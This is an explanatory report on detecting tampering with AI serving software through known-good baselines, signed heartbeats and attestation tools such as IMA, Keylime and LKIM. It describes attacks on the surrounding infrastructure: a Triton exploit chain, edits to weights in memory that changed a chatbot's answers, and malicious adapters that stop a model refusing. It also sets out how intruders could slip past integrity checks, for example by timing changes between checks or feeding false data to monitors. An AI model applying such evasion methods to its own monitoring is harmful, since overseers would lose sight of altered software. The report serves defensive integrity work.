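# Detecting tampering with AI serving software by a known-good baseline and heartbeats

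## What AI serving software is and how it can be altered

AI serving software is the set of programs that load a trained model and use it to answer requests. Every chatbot, coding assistant and document-summarising service depends on it. These programs are files on a disk that run under an ordinary operating system, and anyone with enough rights on the machine can edit or replace them. Without changing the model, they can remove a safety check or copy every conversation to an outside address. The service keeps answering, so its users have little reason to suspect anything.

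One defence against such tampering is to check the software regularly against a list of approved values, called the baseline, which the operator of the service records from the unaltered software. Each machine measures its software at a set interval and sends the result in a signed message, called the heartbeat, to a verifier, which is a party or service outside the machine. A missing heartbeat or a result that does not match the baseline is a warning.

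### One request through a serving host

Suppose someone asks a health chatbot whether to go to the hospital for chest pain. The question reaches a serving host, the physical or virtual machine that runs the serving software. A network front end accepts the connection and checks the customer's access key. A process written in Python, the language used for much of the code around AI models, then adds the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, and splits the text into tokens, the word fragments that a model handles as numbers. The tokens go to the inference engine, the program that selects which users' requests the machine will compute together and in what order.

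The engine does little arithmetic itself. It calls shared libraries, which are files of compiled code that a program loads when needed, and these send the work through a driver to the GPU, the processor that carries out the model's calculations. The GPU combines the tokens with the model's weights and produces the answer one token at a time. An output filter, which may be a list of rules or a second, smaller model, then checks the answer and blocks text that the operator does not want to send.

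The runtime binary is the executable software that loads the model and answers requests, together with the libraries it loads. It includes the front end, the engine, the shared libraries, the filter's code and the Python code, which is stored as text but still executed by the machine. The part of the GPU driver that the engine loads as a library also belongs to the runtime binary, while the part in the kernel, the core of the operating system, belongs to the host.

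The weights are separate from the runtime binary. RAND, an American research institute, defines them as the "learnable parameters that encode the core capabilities" of a model. In practice they are large files of numbers that do nothing until the runtime binary loads them. The configuration is also separate, and contains the settings that name the weights to load, supply the system prompt and fix how strict the filter is. An intruder who sets the filter's threshold so high that nothing triggers it disables the filter as thoroughly as one who rewrites its code, but without changing the runtime binary.

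### Who has the rights to alter it

Five parties have a stake in a serving host. The developer trains the model. The cloud provider owns the machines and rents them out. The operator runs the serving software, and may be the developer, the cloud provider or the customer. The customer is the business that buys access to the model or installs a copy of it, and the end user types the question. A party's ability to tamper depends on whether it holds administrator rights, meaning the power to change any file or process on the machine.

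| Arrangement | Operator | Administrator rights on the serving host |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own data centre | Developer | Developer |
| Developer on rented cloud machines | Developer | Developer inside the virtual machine, cloud provider beneath it |
| Model sold as a cloud provider's managed service | Cloud provider | Cloud provider |
| Customer-controlled environment (the customer's data centre, private cloud account or device) | Customer | Customer, with a cloud provider beneath it if the machines are rented |

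What the table calls "beneath" includes the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the motherboard of almost every server. Through it, staff can restart the machine or replace its firmware, the low-level code built into its hardware, even when the main system is off. A customer may rent a whole physical GPU server and hold every password to its operating system, but the server may still be connected to a management network that the provider runs for many tenants, according to Express Computer's *A 20-year-old flaw just exposed thousands of data centers*. The security researcher HD Moore disclosed 123 confirmed vulnerabilities in BMCs in August 2026, according to Network World's *Out of band, out of mind*. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's own team found 18 more and built nine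 working exploits. An attacker who gets in through a BMC gains power over the host without appearing on any list of its administrators.

Divided control also makes it unclear who is responsible. In 2026 the security firm Lava found more than 2,000 servers that published GPU monitoring data to the open internet with no password. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) reports that 71 of the hosts running NVIDIA's monitoring tool were at one cloud provider, Voltage Park, and that customers had installed the tool on all 71. The provider owned the hardware but could do little more than write to those customers. A flaw in the tool let strangers crash it, which would have left the operator unable to monitor the GPUs.

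### What an alteration can achieve

What an alteration can do depends on where in the stack it is made. The front end and the Python process handle every question as readable text, so a few added lines there can copy prompts elsewhere, including any medical or commercial secrets users have typed. A change to the filter's library can let through answers that the operator meant to block. A change to the engine, or to the system prompt on its way to the model, can shift the answers themselves, sometimes very narrowly. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) quotes the security firm Eclypsium on a coding assistant that an attacker biases towards choosing unsafe components or weakening the checks on security certificates, though users would still see working code.

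An attacker can alter serving software without an insider's password. In August 2025 NVIDIA fixed a set of flaws in Triton Inference Server, its open-source serving software, which more than 25,000 companies use. Researchers at the security firm Wiz had found that three of the flaws, all in the component that runs Python code, could be combined. BeyondMachines' *Vulnerability chain in NVIDIA Triton Inference Server enables complete AI server takeover* (2025) lists their severity scores as 8.1, 7.5 and 5.9 out of 10, while two other flaws in the batch scored 9.8. An attacker with no account could send requests that exploited one flaw to learn a private internal detail, then use that detail with the other two to access the server's memory and take full control of the machine. BeyondMachines says the possible results include theft of the model and manipulation of its responses. Version 25.07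 fixed the three flaws. The advisory presents the chain as a research finding and names no victim.

The Wiz researchers got in through the runtime binary, but a demonstration that Eclypsium published with NVIDIA on 29 October 2026 bypassed it. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, which carries CNN's account, describes two results. In one, researchers remotely altered a model's weights so that it assigned a far higher probability to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, a model on the tampered machine told a user with chest pain to stay at home. The attack went through a data processing unit (DPU), a separate processor that handles networking and other chores for a data-centre server and can, under some settings, read and write the server's main memory, and the change took less than a minute.

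In this kind of attack, the attacker edits the copies already in memory, so the weights file, runtime binary and configuration on disk could all remain unchanged and pass inspection. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) reproduces a passage from Eclypsium's report that describes an "integrity gap" between what the machine loaded and what is producing the answers. A scheme that only measures files cannot detect changes made in that gap.

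Eclypsium's demonstration is good evidence that the attack works on a machine with weak settings, but it doesn't show how many machines have them. The attacker needs a position on a network that reaches the DPU or the BMC, and someone must have switched certain protections off. NVIDIA's spokesperson told CNN that the scenarios contained nothing new to the industry and that strong memory protections block the path. Two outside specialists whom CNN consulted found the work credible, though one of them, Joe FitzPatrick, added that it was fundamentally the same as other attacks through direct memory access. Both companies have a commercial interest in the result, though that doesn't make it wrong. Eclypsium sells a platform that checks the firmware and hardware of AI servers, and it announced its entry into NVIDIA's programme for start-ups ten months before the demonstration (Eclypsium, 2025).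 The company's own summary, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), stresses that the compromise stays out of sight of traditional security controls, which is the gap its product addresses. NVIDIA sells the DPU as a place from which to watch a server even after an intruder has taken over the host.

Two other experiments show what a check of software could and could not detect. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) used a malicious Python module to rewrite weights in GPU memory. Their method, rank-one model editing, changes one of the model's tables of numbers by adding a correction built from a single column and a single row, which is enough to change the model's answers about a chosen fact. They work for Stealthium, which sells a sensor for this kind of attack, and they ran the test in the company's own laboratory. The serving process had to load the module, so a baseline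 that covered every Python file could have detected it. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, reports that University of Toronto researchers reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by flipping a single bit in GPU memory. That attack left no foreign code in the serving process to find, although the operator would probably notice such a large drop in accuracy.

### What has happened in production

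All of these are demonstrations. The closest real incidents from autumn 2026 involve stolen access. An intruder was active on Brev, NVIDIA's cloud platform for AI developers, between 4 and 20 October, and may have obtained keys to customers' virtual machines. NVIDIA replaced the keys and told customers it had found no sign of misuse, according to Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys*. Wiz counted at least nine AI developer platforms with security incidents that month, including Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies. The intruders were looking for stored credentials, and in one case used a stolen key to make about 800,000 calls to AI models in 30 hours.

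A thief with keys like those exposed at Brev could have replaced a library on a serving host, if the keys had the right permissions. No report of these incidents describes anyone doing so, and this report documents no case of a heartbeat detecting an altered runtime binary in production. The argument for the scheme therefore rests on what researchers have shown to be possible. The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that such tampering hasn't happened, since an operator who never measures the software would not know that someone had changed it.

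### The tools of an integrity check

A hash is a short value that a fixed calculation produces from a file of any length. The widely used SHA-256 function always produces a 256-bit hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives an entirely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given file's SHA-256 hash. Companies already use hashes to check running software. JFrog's *Integrity Violation Explainability* describes a product whose sensors report the SHA-256 hash of each running container image (a program packaged with its libraries) so that a central service can compare it with the stored original. A mismatch proves that the files differ but doesn't show whether an attack or a routine update caused the difference.

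The sender of a message computes a digital signature for it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact message. A valid signature does not prove that the message is true, because an intruder who controls the signing program can use it to sign false reports.

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a chip, or a virtual device that imitates one, that stores measurements and signs reports of them with a key the operating system cannot extract. Software can add measurements to the TPM's registers but cannot reset the registers to a value of its choice. Keylime, an open-source attestation system, relies on TPMs. Its *Attestation Security* lists three kinds of supported evidence: records of how the machine started, the Linux kernel's log of file measurements, and the TPM's registers.

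A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a machine, designed so that even the machine's administrator cannot read or alter its contents. AMD, Intel and Arm build TEEs into their processors, and NVIDIA has extended them to GPUs. A TEE would hinder a cloud employee trying to read prompts from memory. It does not protect against flaws in the serving software running inside it, so an attack like the Triton chain would still work.

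Attestation is signed evidence about a machine's state that a remote party can check, typically a set of hashes that a TPM or TEE has signed. Most attestation describes the machine at startup, but a serving host may then run for weeks.

### MITRE's draft framework

MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* aims to repeat the check throughout those weeks. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the American government, wrote the framework with the University of Kansas and two companies, Fr0ntierX and Invary. MITRE (2026) released version 0.9.6 as a public review draft on 16 July 2026 and took comments until 31 August. The draft sorts evidence into layers, which Invary summarises as the state of the hardware platform, the state of the installed software, and the behaviour of the system after launch. An altered filter library belongs to the second layer.

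The framework is a design that nobody has yet shown to work as a whole. In MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026), the working group states that it has done no formal threat assessment, testing or validation against the threat catalogues it drew on. It leaves "empirical validation of the listed mitigations against a reference implementation" to future work. The companies involved also have products in the field. Fr0ntierX develops a platform for running cloud workloads inside TEEs, and Invary sells software that checks the kernel of a running system. The annex cites Invary's product as its example of a defence against kernel tampering.

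The threat model is still useful because its limits are clear. It assumes that the opponent is powerful, such as an insider at the cloud provider with full control of the host's operating system, network and disks, and that the processor maker's hardware can be trusted. It excludes attacks that change only data in a program's memory and run no new code. Such an attack could disable a filter that checks an on/off value in memory.

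### A fleet with one altered library

In a hypothetical case, an operator runs 1,000 serving hosts with the same model, configuration and runtime binary. A shared library applies the output filter. On one host, an intruder with administrator rights replaces that library with a version that approves every answer. The intruder leaves the weights, the rest of the runtime binary and the other 999 hosts unchanged.

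Suppose the fleet answers 2,000 requests a second, spread evenly across its hosts, and the filter should block one answer in 1,000. The altered host then sends out 7,200 unfiltered answers an hour, about seven of which the filter should have blocked. The whole fleet normally blocks 172,800 answers a day. The alteration lowers that total by about 173, which is too little to detect because chance alone changes it by about 400 from one day to the next. A separate graph for each host would show one machine with no blocks, unless the intruder's library also reported false ones, which it could do because the same code applies the filter and counts the blocks.

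## What counts as the known-good baseline

To detect the altered filter library on that one host, the verifier needs a record of the genuine library. The baseline's entry for it could give the file's path, its SHA-256 hash, the hosts it applies to and the person who approved it. The verifier compares each entry with a measurement, which is a hash or other recorded fact about the software present or running on the host. The intruder's version has a different hash, so the host fails the comparison.

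Checking the listed hashes is not enough, because an intruder could leave every listed file alone and add a new library, or delete the filter. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), the MITRE draft described above, therefore requires that every listed item is present and unmodified and that the host has loaded no executable code from outside the list. Let B(i) be the set of approved values for item i, and M(i) the value measured on the host. The host passes if M(i) is in B(i) for every required item and every executable item it has loaded has an entry in B. Each B(i) is a set because two versions of a file may be acceptable at once, as during an update.

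The list can omit files such as logs, which change constantly, so nobody could approve their contents in advance. But the operator's choice of items limits what the scheme can detect, since an omitted data file can change without causing a mismatch.

### Tripwire

Gene Kim and Eugene Spafford of Purdue University built Tripwire, the best-known early tool of this kind, and described it in *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire* (1994). An administrator listed the files to watch and which attributes of each to check. For a system program these might include its contents, owner and permissions, while a log file could grow without causing an alarm. Tripwire recorded the current values in a database. On later runs it recalculated them and reported any added, deleted or changed files.

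An intruder who can edit Tripwire's database can make it match the altered files, so Kim and Spafford advised administrators to keep it on read-only media. A heartbeat scheme solves the same problem by keeping the baseline with a verifier outside the serving host. Tripwire also took its baseline from the machine it was going to watch, so the baseline was reliable only if the administrator was right that the machine was clean. An operator with 1,000 identical serving hosts can instead take the values from the build, before the software reaches any of them.

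### Signatures, bills of materials and learned profiles

A signature shows whose key signed a piece of software, but not whether the software belongs on this host today. If the maker of the filter library signs its releases, the intruder's version fails a signature check. But a test version from the same maker passes, and so does a release from two years ago or anything the intruder signs with a stolen key.

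A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of the components in a program, usually with their version numbers. It is most useful when someone discovers a flaw in a library and the operator has to find every host that contains it. An altered filter library can keep the original's name and version number, so it would still match a bill that lists only those details. Some bills also include hashes, which the operator can copy into the baseline. Spina and colleagues require the bill to be compared with the log of what the machine loaded at startup, which would expose a component missing from the bill.

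A learned profile records how a program normally behaves, such as which outside addresses it contacts and how often it opens files. It could expose a library that copies prompts to a new address, but it would probably miss one that approves every answer, because that library can open the same files and make the same connections as before. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who stays within the profile will not trigger an alarm. They treat any mismatch in the installed software as a failure, but let operators run behavioural monitoring in a learning mode that logs deviations without cutting the host off. That difference is reasonable because changes in traffic alter a program's behaviour but not its files' hashes.

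### From build to retirement

Suppose the operator wants to replace version 4.1 of the filter library with version 4.2. A build machine, separate from the serving hosts, compiles the reviewed source code and packages the result. It hashes every file in the package and signs the list of hashes with a key that no serving host holds, so an intruder on a host cannot add the hash of an altered library. The operator sends the signed list to the verifier.

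At this point version 4.2 is genuine but not yet approved. Someone with authority over the fleet has to approve it before the hosts may run it, and that person should not have written the change. If the build system's signature counted as approval, anyone who got code into the build would also get it into the baseline.

The operator has to approve version 4.2 before the first host installs it and retire version 4.1 after the last host has replaced it. At 100 hosts an hour, the update takes ten hours to cover the fleet, and the baseline accepts both versions throughout. During that time, an intruder could put version 4.1 back on an updated host without causing a mismatch. The verifier can close most of this gap by retiring version 4.1 for each host as soon as that host reports version 4.2.

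For software that comes from outside, the operator needs another source of values. Keylime includes a tool that can generate a baseline from a directory of a machine's files or from a software package repository. The repository is usually the better choice because its values come from the packages as published, not from a machine that someone may have altered.

Retired baselines are still useful for investigations. Red Hat's *Keylime's durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) describes a system that lets an auditor replay past attestation events. If the operator learns in June that the approved version 4.2 was malicious, such records can show which hosts were running it in May. The operator also needs to know which baseline was in force on each date to tell whether a host that passed in May should have passed.

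### Reproducible builds

An intruder on the build machine could alter the library before anyone hashes it, and the operator would then approve the altered version. Reproducible builds make this easier to detect. A build is reproducible if anyone who runs it on the same source code with the same tools gets the same file, bit for bit. Ordinary builds often aren't reproducible because the tools insert the current time or a folder name, or pack files in a varying order. Once developers have removed these differences, two teams can build version 4.2 on separate machines and compare the hashes, which will differ if an intruder has altered the output of only one machine.

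Matching hashes don't prove that the source code is harmless. If the reviewers missed a backdoor, both teams would compile it, and a compromised compiler could give both teams the same bad binary. A reproducible build also doesn't cover libraries that the program loads from the host at startup. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) points out that such a library can change while the program's own hash stays the same. If the filter library is loaded this way, it needs its own entry in the baseline.

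### Checking software whose code is secret

A hospital that sends patients' questions to a vendor's health chatbot may want to check the server's software for itself. If the source code is public and the build is reproducible, the hospital can build the program and calculate its hash. It can also calculate the hash if the vendor publishes only the finished program. But many vendors publish neither and supply only a hash. A match then shows only that the server is running the file the vendor hashed, and the hospital still can't tell whether that file contains a backdoor.

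Imamura's solution uses two programs that run inside TEEs. One is an attestable builder, an idea that Imamura takes from Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), and the other is an attestable auditor, which is new. The procedure works as follows:

1. The vendor gives its secret source code to the builder, which compiles it and issues a signed certificate. The certificate contains a hash of the source, a hash of the build settings and the measurement of the finished program.
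2. The vendor gives the same source code to the auditor, which runs a set of automatic tests. Its certificate contains the same two hashes, the test settings and the results.
3. The hospital requests attestation from the server and receives the measurement of the program that is running.
4. The hospital checks that this measurement equals the one in the builder's certificate, and that the two certificates contain the same source and settings hashes.

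If everything matches, the running program came from source code that produced those test results, and the hospital has seen neither the source code nor the program. The hospital must be able to inspect the builder and the auditor, so Imamura requires both to be open source with reproducible builds, or at least available as finished programs. Otherwise the hospital would have to trust whoever supplied those two tools instead of the vendor.

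The method also works for secret weights. An open-source inference server can hash the weights it loads, and the auditor's certificate can report how those weights scored on a safety test. Imamura's example is a test of resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads.

The prototype is much smaller than the design. It runs on Intel SGX, a TEE for single programs, and checks that a Python script's syntax is valid before scanning it with Bandit, a tool that looks for insecure coding patterns. It produced a valid signed report linking the results to the script's hash, which shows that existing tools can generate such certificates. However, Imamura did not use the prototype to test the whole chain from a running server back to the audited source. The two tests are also weak evidence of good behaviour, since a filter that approves every answer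 could be written in three lines of valid Python with no insecure patterns and pass both.

Even with a complete system and better tests, the hospital would have to trust the processor's maker, the compiler inside the builder and the test tools inside the auditor. A vendor could also run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so Imamura advises customers to specify which tests they require. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement mathematically without revealing the secret behind it, would remove the need to trust the hardware. Imamura rejects them because the processing they need grows with the size of the computation, which makes them impractical for a computation as large as a software build.

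Physical access is a more serious problem. Imamura cites an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers extracted the signing keys of current TEEs by tapping the connection to the machine's memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. A vendor that did this to its own machine could forge both certificates. Imamura therefore wants a neutral party to host the builder and the auditor, and suggests a cloud provider. That works less well for AI, because some large cloud providers sell their own models and might want a competitor's source code or weights.

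### Signing a model's weights

The developer of a model can sign its weights much as a software maker signs a program. Spina and colleagues list the weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and the model's configuration in one manifest, which the publisher signs. Signing them together stops an intruder from combining genuine weights with a different configuration. As with a program, the signature doesn't show which model this host should be running, so the baseline also has to name the approved release.

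A model's weights can take up more than 100 gigabytes. At an assumed two gigabytes a second, a host would need 50 seconds to hash 100 gigabytes each time it started. Spina and colleagues consider this delay unacceptable and recommend authenticated encryption instead, which adds a short check value to the encrypted file so that decryption fails if anyone has changed the data. The host has to decrypt the weights anyway, so the check adds little time.

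Spina and colleagues describe the result as equivalent to hashing. That is true only against an intruder without the encryption key, because anyone with the key can encrypt altered weights and produce a valid check value for them. The host should therefore also check the publisher's signature. Neither check detects edits to weights in memory, like those in Eclypsium's demonstration.

### Who may approve a value

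Spina and colleagues divide the baseline into two tiers. The platform vendor sets the values for the kernel, the rest of the operating system and the monitoring software. The tenant, the customer renting the environment, sets the values for its own applications and cannot override the vendor's. This rule is meant to stop an insider at the tenant who has valid credentials for deploying software from approving a modified kernel. To enforce it, the software that compares measurements with the baseline has to distinguish the two tiers, for example by requiring a different signing key for each.

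This would not help with the altered filter library. The filter is application software, so its value belongs to the tenant's tier, and an insider authorised to approve the tenant's values could approve the altered version. Requiring two employees to sign each new value would be a better defence.

*Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) describes a different arrangement, in which the tenant gives Keylime the approved values for the physical server it rents. This suits a tenant that distrusts its cloud provider, because the provider's staff cannot approve a modified kernel alone. MITRE's arrangement suits a platform vendor that worries about its tenants' staff. An operator that worries about both could require the vendor and the tenant to sign every kernel value, but urgent patches would then have to wait for both signatures.

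### Hard cases

If a host installs a security patch to a shared library, the library's hash changes and the host no longer matches the baseline, even though it is now safer than the rest of the fleet. Reporting the mismatch is still correct, because nobody has approved the new hash. Once the operator approves the new hash and retires the old one, the unpatched hosts fail the check instead.

It is harder to set a baseline for adapters, which are small files of additional weights that change a model's behaviour. The engine can load an adapter while it is running, often a different one for each customer. A malicious adapter could stop the model from refusing dangerous requests while the runtime binary and the main weights file still matched the baseline. The operator therefore needs a list of approved adapters, and the host has to measure each one before the engine loads it. This is manageable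 if the operator makes all the adapters itself. If 500 customers each upload a new one every week, the operator has 26,000 adapters a year to approve and no known-good copies to compare them with. It can still confirm that the host loaded the file the customer uploaded, which protects the customer from an intruder but doesn't show that the adapter is safe.

Some tampering leaves every file unchanged. Programs read environment variables, which are named settings that the operating system passes to them at launch. Suppose developers use one of these variables to switch off the filter during testing, and an intruder sets it on one host. If the baseline contains only file hashes, the host still matches it. Spina and colleagues recommend keeping filter rules and system prompts in separate files and hashing those files, which would expose an edited rule but not this variable. The baseline has to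 include the variable and its approved value. A single hash of all the variables would not work well, because some contain passwords or the machine's name, which differ from host to host. The operator could also take the simpler step of removing the switch from the production version of the filter.

A validly signed older version can be as dangerous as an altered one. An intruder could reinstall a version of Triton from before 25.07 and later use the flaws that Wiz found to get back in. Any signature from its maker would still be valid, and the baseline exposes the change only if the operator has removed the old version's hash from it. For firmware and GPU drivers, Spina and colleagues also require a minimum version, which rules out every earlier release at once. The intruder might instead give the verifier an outdated signed baseline that still approves the old software. To prevent this,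 the operator can number its baselines in order, and the verifier can refuse any numbered lower than the last one it accepted.

Inference engines may also compile some of their GPU code when they first start and save the result to a file. That file doesn't exist when the operator makes the baseline, and its contents can vary with the GPU model and driver version. Spina and colleagues warn that file measurements may miss code that a program generates at run time, and recommend behavioural monitoring as a supplement. An operator can often do better by compiling the code in advance for every combination of GPU model and driver version in its fleet. With four GPU models and three driver versions, it would have to approve up to 12 versions of each file.

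The last case is a baseline recorded after the compromise. An operator that has run a service for a year without a baseline may measure a working host and approve whatever it finds. Red Hat's *Configuring Keylime for measured boot attestation* gives a command that creates a baseline for how a machine starts, using the system's current state. Suppose the operator records its file hashes in the same way, a month after an intruder replaced the filter library. The altered library's hash is now the approved one, so every later check passes, and a clean copy of the library would set off the alarm.

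Such a list is approved but not known to be good. The operator can compare hosts before approving anything, and if 999 have one hash and the last has another, it knows which host to investigate. This comparison would not detect an intruder's change to the package that all 1,000 hosts installed, because their hashes would all match. To detect that change, the operator needs an independent value, such as the hash of a fresh build on a separate machine.

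### False alarms from routine updates

Routine updates are a known cause of false alarms. Red Hat warns that a startup baseline made from a system's current state is "very strict", and that the system will fail attestation after any kernel or system update.

Ruffin and colleagues examined the problem in a 2025 case study of Keylime, *Towards Continuous Integrity Attestation and Its Challenges in Practice*. Their experiments showed that unexpected operating system updates can make an honest machine fail attestation, according to *PRA-TLS* (2026), in which Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues propose their own attestation protocol. The case study also identified five vulnerabilities that let an attacker avoid detection by the Linux kernel's file measurements, so the same system could raise false alarms and miss real attacks. *PRA-TLS* doesn't give the length of the experiments or a rate of false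 alarms. Its account is good evidence that updates cause the problem, but an operator can't use it to estimate how many alarms to expect.

Suppose each of the 1,000 serving hosts installs updates automatically once a week, and every update changes at least one listed file. If nobody updates the baseline first, the fleet produces 52,000 false alarms a year. An intruder who alters one host adds one real alarm, but by then the staff will probably have stopped investigating alarms.

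Under MITRE's rules the alarms would also stop the service. Spina and colleagues allow no warning level for installed software, so any mismatch means an immediate loss of trust. One unannounced update could shut down the whole fleet overnight. After one such shutdown, an operator may be tempted to take the files that caused it off the list, and an intruder could then alter them without causing a mismatch.

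Sasaki and colleagues report that dynamically generated policies, meaning baselines that software produces as conditions change, reduce false alarms and missed attacks. They add that verification still depends on continuous online monitoring. An operator can also turn off automatic updates, copy new packages into its own repository, generate their hashes with Keylime's tool, and approve the hashes before any host installs the packages. An updated host then matches the baseline from its first measurement.

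This takes time, and the hosts run software with a known flaw until it is done. It also makes the repository a target, because if the operator approves every hash the tool generates, an intruder who gets one package into the repository has that package approved for all 1,000 hosts.

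## How a running server is measured

A list of approved hashes is useful only if the verifier can compare it with the software that is answering requests. That software exists on a serving host in three forms. The first is the file on disk, such as the filter library. The second is the code as the operating system loads it into memory when the serving process starts. The third is whatever the process's memory contains at a given moment as it runs, including the code, the values it works with and the model's weights. An intruder can change one of these forms without changing the others.

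ADMIN Magazine's *Detecting system compromise* describes the traditional measurement as a hash of the program's file on disk, or of the executable part of its image in memory just before it runs. Neither hash covers what happens to the program afterwards.

| Change on the serving host | Hash of the file on disk | Record made at loading | Check of memory now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered filter library on disk, service not yet restarted | Mismatch | Match | Match, because the genuine code is still running |
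| Altered library running, genuine file back on disk | Match | Mismatch | Mismatch, if the check reads the serving process's memory |
| Library's code edited in memory | Match | Match | Mismatch, if the check reads the serving process's memory |
| Filter switched off by a value in memory | Match | Match | Mismatch only if the check knows the correct value |
| Weights edited in GPU memory | Match | Match | Mismatch only if the check reads GPU memory |

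### How Linux records the files it loads

Linux can make the record at loading with its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), a part of the kernel that hashes files as programs open them. IMA dates from 2004, according to *PDRIMA* (2025), which proposes a related tool for TEEs on Arm processors. The Linux kernel documentation's *ima policy* describes its output as a list of hash values for executables and other sensitive system files. On a serving host it works as follows:

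1. The machine starts, and the TPM's registers 0 to 9 receive a summary of the firmware and start-up software. IMA hashes those registers and puts the result first in its log.
2. IMA reads its policy, a set of rules that select which files to measure. The rules might cover every program the machine executes, every shared library and every file the administrator account reads.
3. The serving process asks for the filter library. The kernel finds that a rule covers it and hashes the file before the process can use it.
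4. IMA adds the hash and the file's path to the log. It also passes the entry to the TPM, which updates another register, usually number 10.
5. The verifier obtains the log and a signed copy of the register. It checks that the two agree, then compares each hash in the log with the baseline.

If the register contains v and the new entry is w, the TPM replaces v with hash(v, w), the hash of the two joined together, so the final value depends on every entry and their order. The verifier repeats this calculation from the beginning of the log until its result matches the signed value, which the IMA documentation's *IMA Event Log* calls replaying the log. If an intruder deletes the line for the altered library, replaying the log no longer produces the signed value.

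Sasaki and colleagues explain that in Keylime, a program on the host collects the log and the signed register, and a verifier elsewhere evaluates them and sends out a revocation notice if the host fails the check. Measuring ordinary program files adds little overhead. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* reports a stress test in which the researchers compiled the Linux kernel while IMA measured every file that the machine executed or the administrator account read. They saw no noticeable slowdown, and Keylime could detect a violation in under one second.

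IMA can also block files, a separate function that the IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts* calls appraisal. The kernel compares a file's hash with a required value and refuses to open the file if they differ. This would stop the altered filter library from loading, but it would also block an unapproved security patch and so stop the service.

The log records what the host has loaded since it started, not what it is running now. According to the IMA project's wiki on SourceForge, IMA adds a file's measurement to the log once and then caches it. Suppose a host loads version 4.1 of the filter library on Monday and version 4.2 on Tuesday. Both hashes stay in the log until the next restart, and if the host returns to version 4.1 on Wednesday, IMA may not add a new entry. A verifier that has retired version 4.1 for this host therefore cannot tell from the log whether the host is running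 it again. Restarting each host after its update solves this because the restart begins a new log.

The policy needs as much care as the baseline. The demonstration policy in Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* starts by excluding several special file systems whose contents the kernel generates. This is sensible because those contents change constantly, but an executable file in any excluded location would never be logged.

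### The gap between check and use

IMA hashes a file slightly before the program uses it, so the file can change in between. IMA cannot prevent this, but it can report when someone might have exploited the gap. According to a patch submitted to the Linux kernel in February 2025, IMA records a violation if a program opens a measured file for reading while another has it open for writing, or opens it for writing while another is still reading it. In both cases, the hash in the log may not match what the reader received.

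The gap after loading is much longer, because a serving host may use the same loaded code for weeks. Invary's *Runtime Integrity, Explained* mentions a recent kernel exploit that corrupts a page of memory but leaves the file on disk unchanged, so comparing disk hashes does not detect it.

Measuring memory repeatedly shortens the gap to the time between checks. If checks run every 60 seconds, an alteration that starts at a random moment and lasts 20 seconds has a one-in-three chance of being present at a check. An intruder who knows the schedule can time the alteration to fall between checks. Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*, exclude this intruder from their security claims. They assume that nobody can corrupt the kernel quickly enough to do this, on the grounds that such corruption takes skilled work and therefore time.

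### What kernel-memory checks add

IMA's code and policy are in the kernel's memory, so an intruder who controls the kernel can rewrite the policy or switch IMA off. *PDRIMA* reviews several extensions of IMA and finds that they all still depend on a correct kernel. openEuler's *Kernel Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA)*, the manual for one Linux distribution, also assumes a correct kernel for its own extension and relies on separate memory checks to justify that assumption.

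A kernel-memory check reads parts of the running kernel and compares them with what an unaltered kernel would contain. Spina and colleagues list four targets. One is the system call table, which directs each request from a program, such as opening a file, to the kernel function that handles it. An intruder who redirects an entry could make the kernel return false results to the tools that look for altered files. The other targets are the table that directs hardware interrupts, the list of loaded kernel modules, and the links between the kernel's internal data structures. Hashing the tables is simple, but checking the links takes a specialised tool.

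The best-documented tool is the Linux Kernel Integrity Measurer (LKIM), developed by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Invary, which holds the exclusive license, says its version records the kernel as a graph, often with several hundred thousand connected objects, and compares it with the baseline on another machine.

Thomas and colleagues tested LKIM on a computer that screens emails passing between two networks. They inserted a malicious kernel module, and the next LKIM measurement detected it. They also replaced the computer's access-control policy while they controlled the kernel, and a separate measurement of the policy detected the change. A full round of measurements took 5.48 seconds on average, including 5.05 seconds for LKIM. With a round every 15 seconds, the computer processed 1.3% fewer emails in ten minutes. This is a small slowdown, but the test machine was a four-core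 desktop that ran no AI model.

The same experiments exposed a weakness in LKIM, which gets its information from the kernel it is measuring. A rootkit (malicious software that hides inside the kernel) could feed it false data if the rootkit's author had studied LKIM closely. Thomas and colleagues also showed that a compromised kernel can disable IMA, which would let an intruder replace LKIM with a program that always reports good results. Their threat model excludes intruders with this specialised knowledge, but they recommend running LKIM in a separate virtual machine and reading the kernel's memory from outside, as an older version did. Spina and colleagues add that checks of the standard tables miss code attached through the kernel's own tracing features, unless the tool also lists those attachments.

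The favourable evidence comes from people connected to the product. One author of the experiments works for the NSA, and MITRE's draft lists another, Perry Alexander, as a contributor from Invary. An independent test on a GPU server would be stronger evidence.

Even a perfect kernel check would miss an edit to the filter library's code, because that code is in the serving process's memory. Thomas and colleagues see two ways to protect a process. A tool can re-examine its memory against rules derived from the program's source code, but this is delicate work that has to be done separately for each program. Or the operator can start a fresh process for each request and discard it afterwards, so that corruption from one request cannot affect the next.

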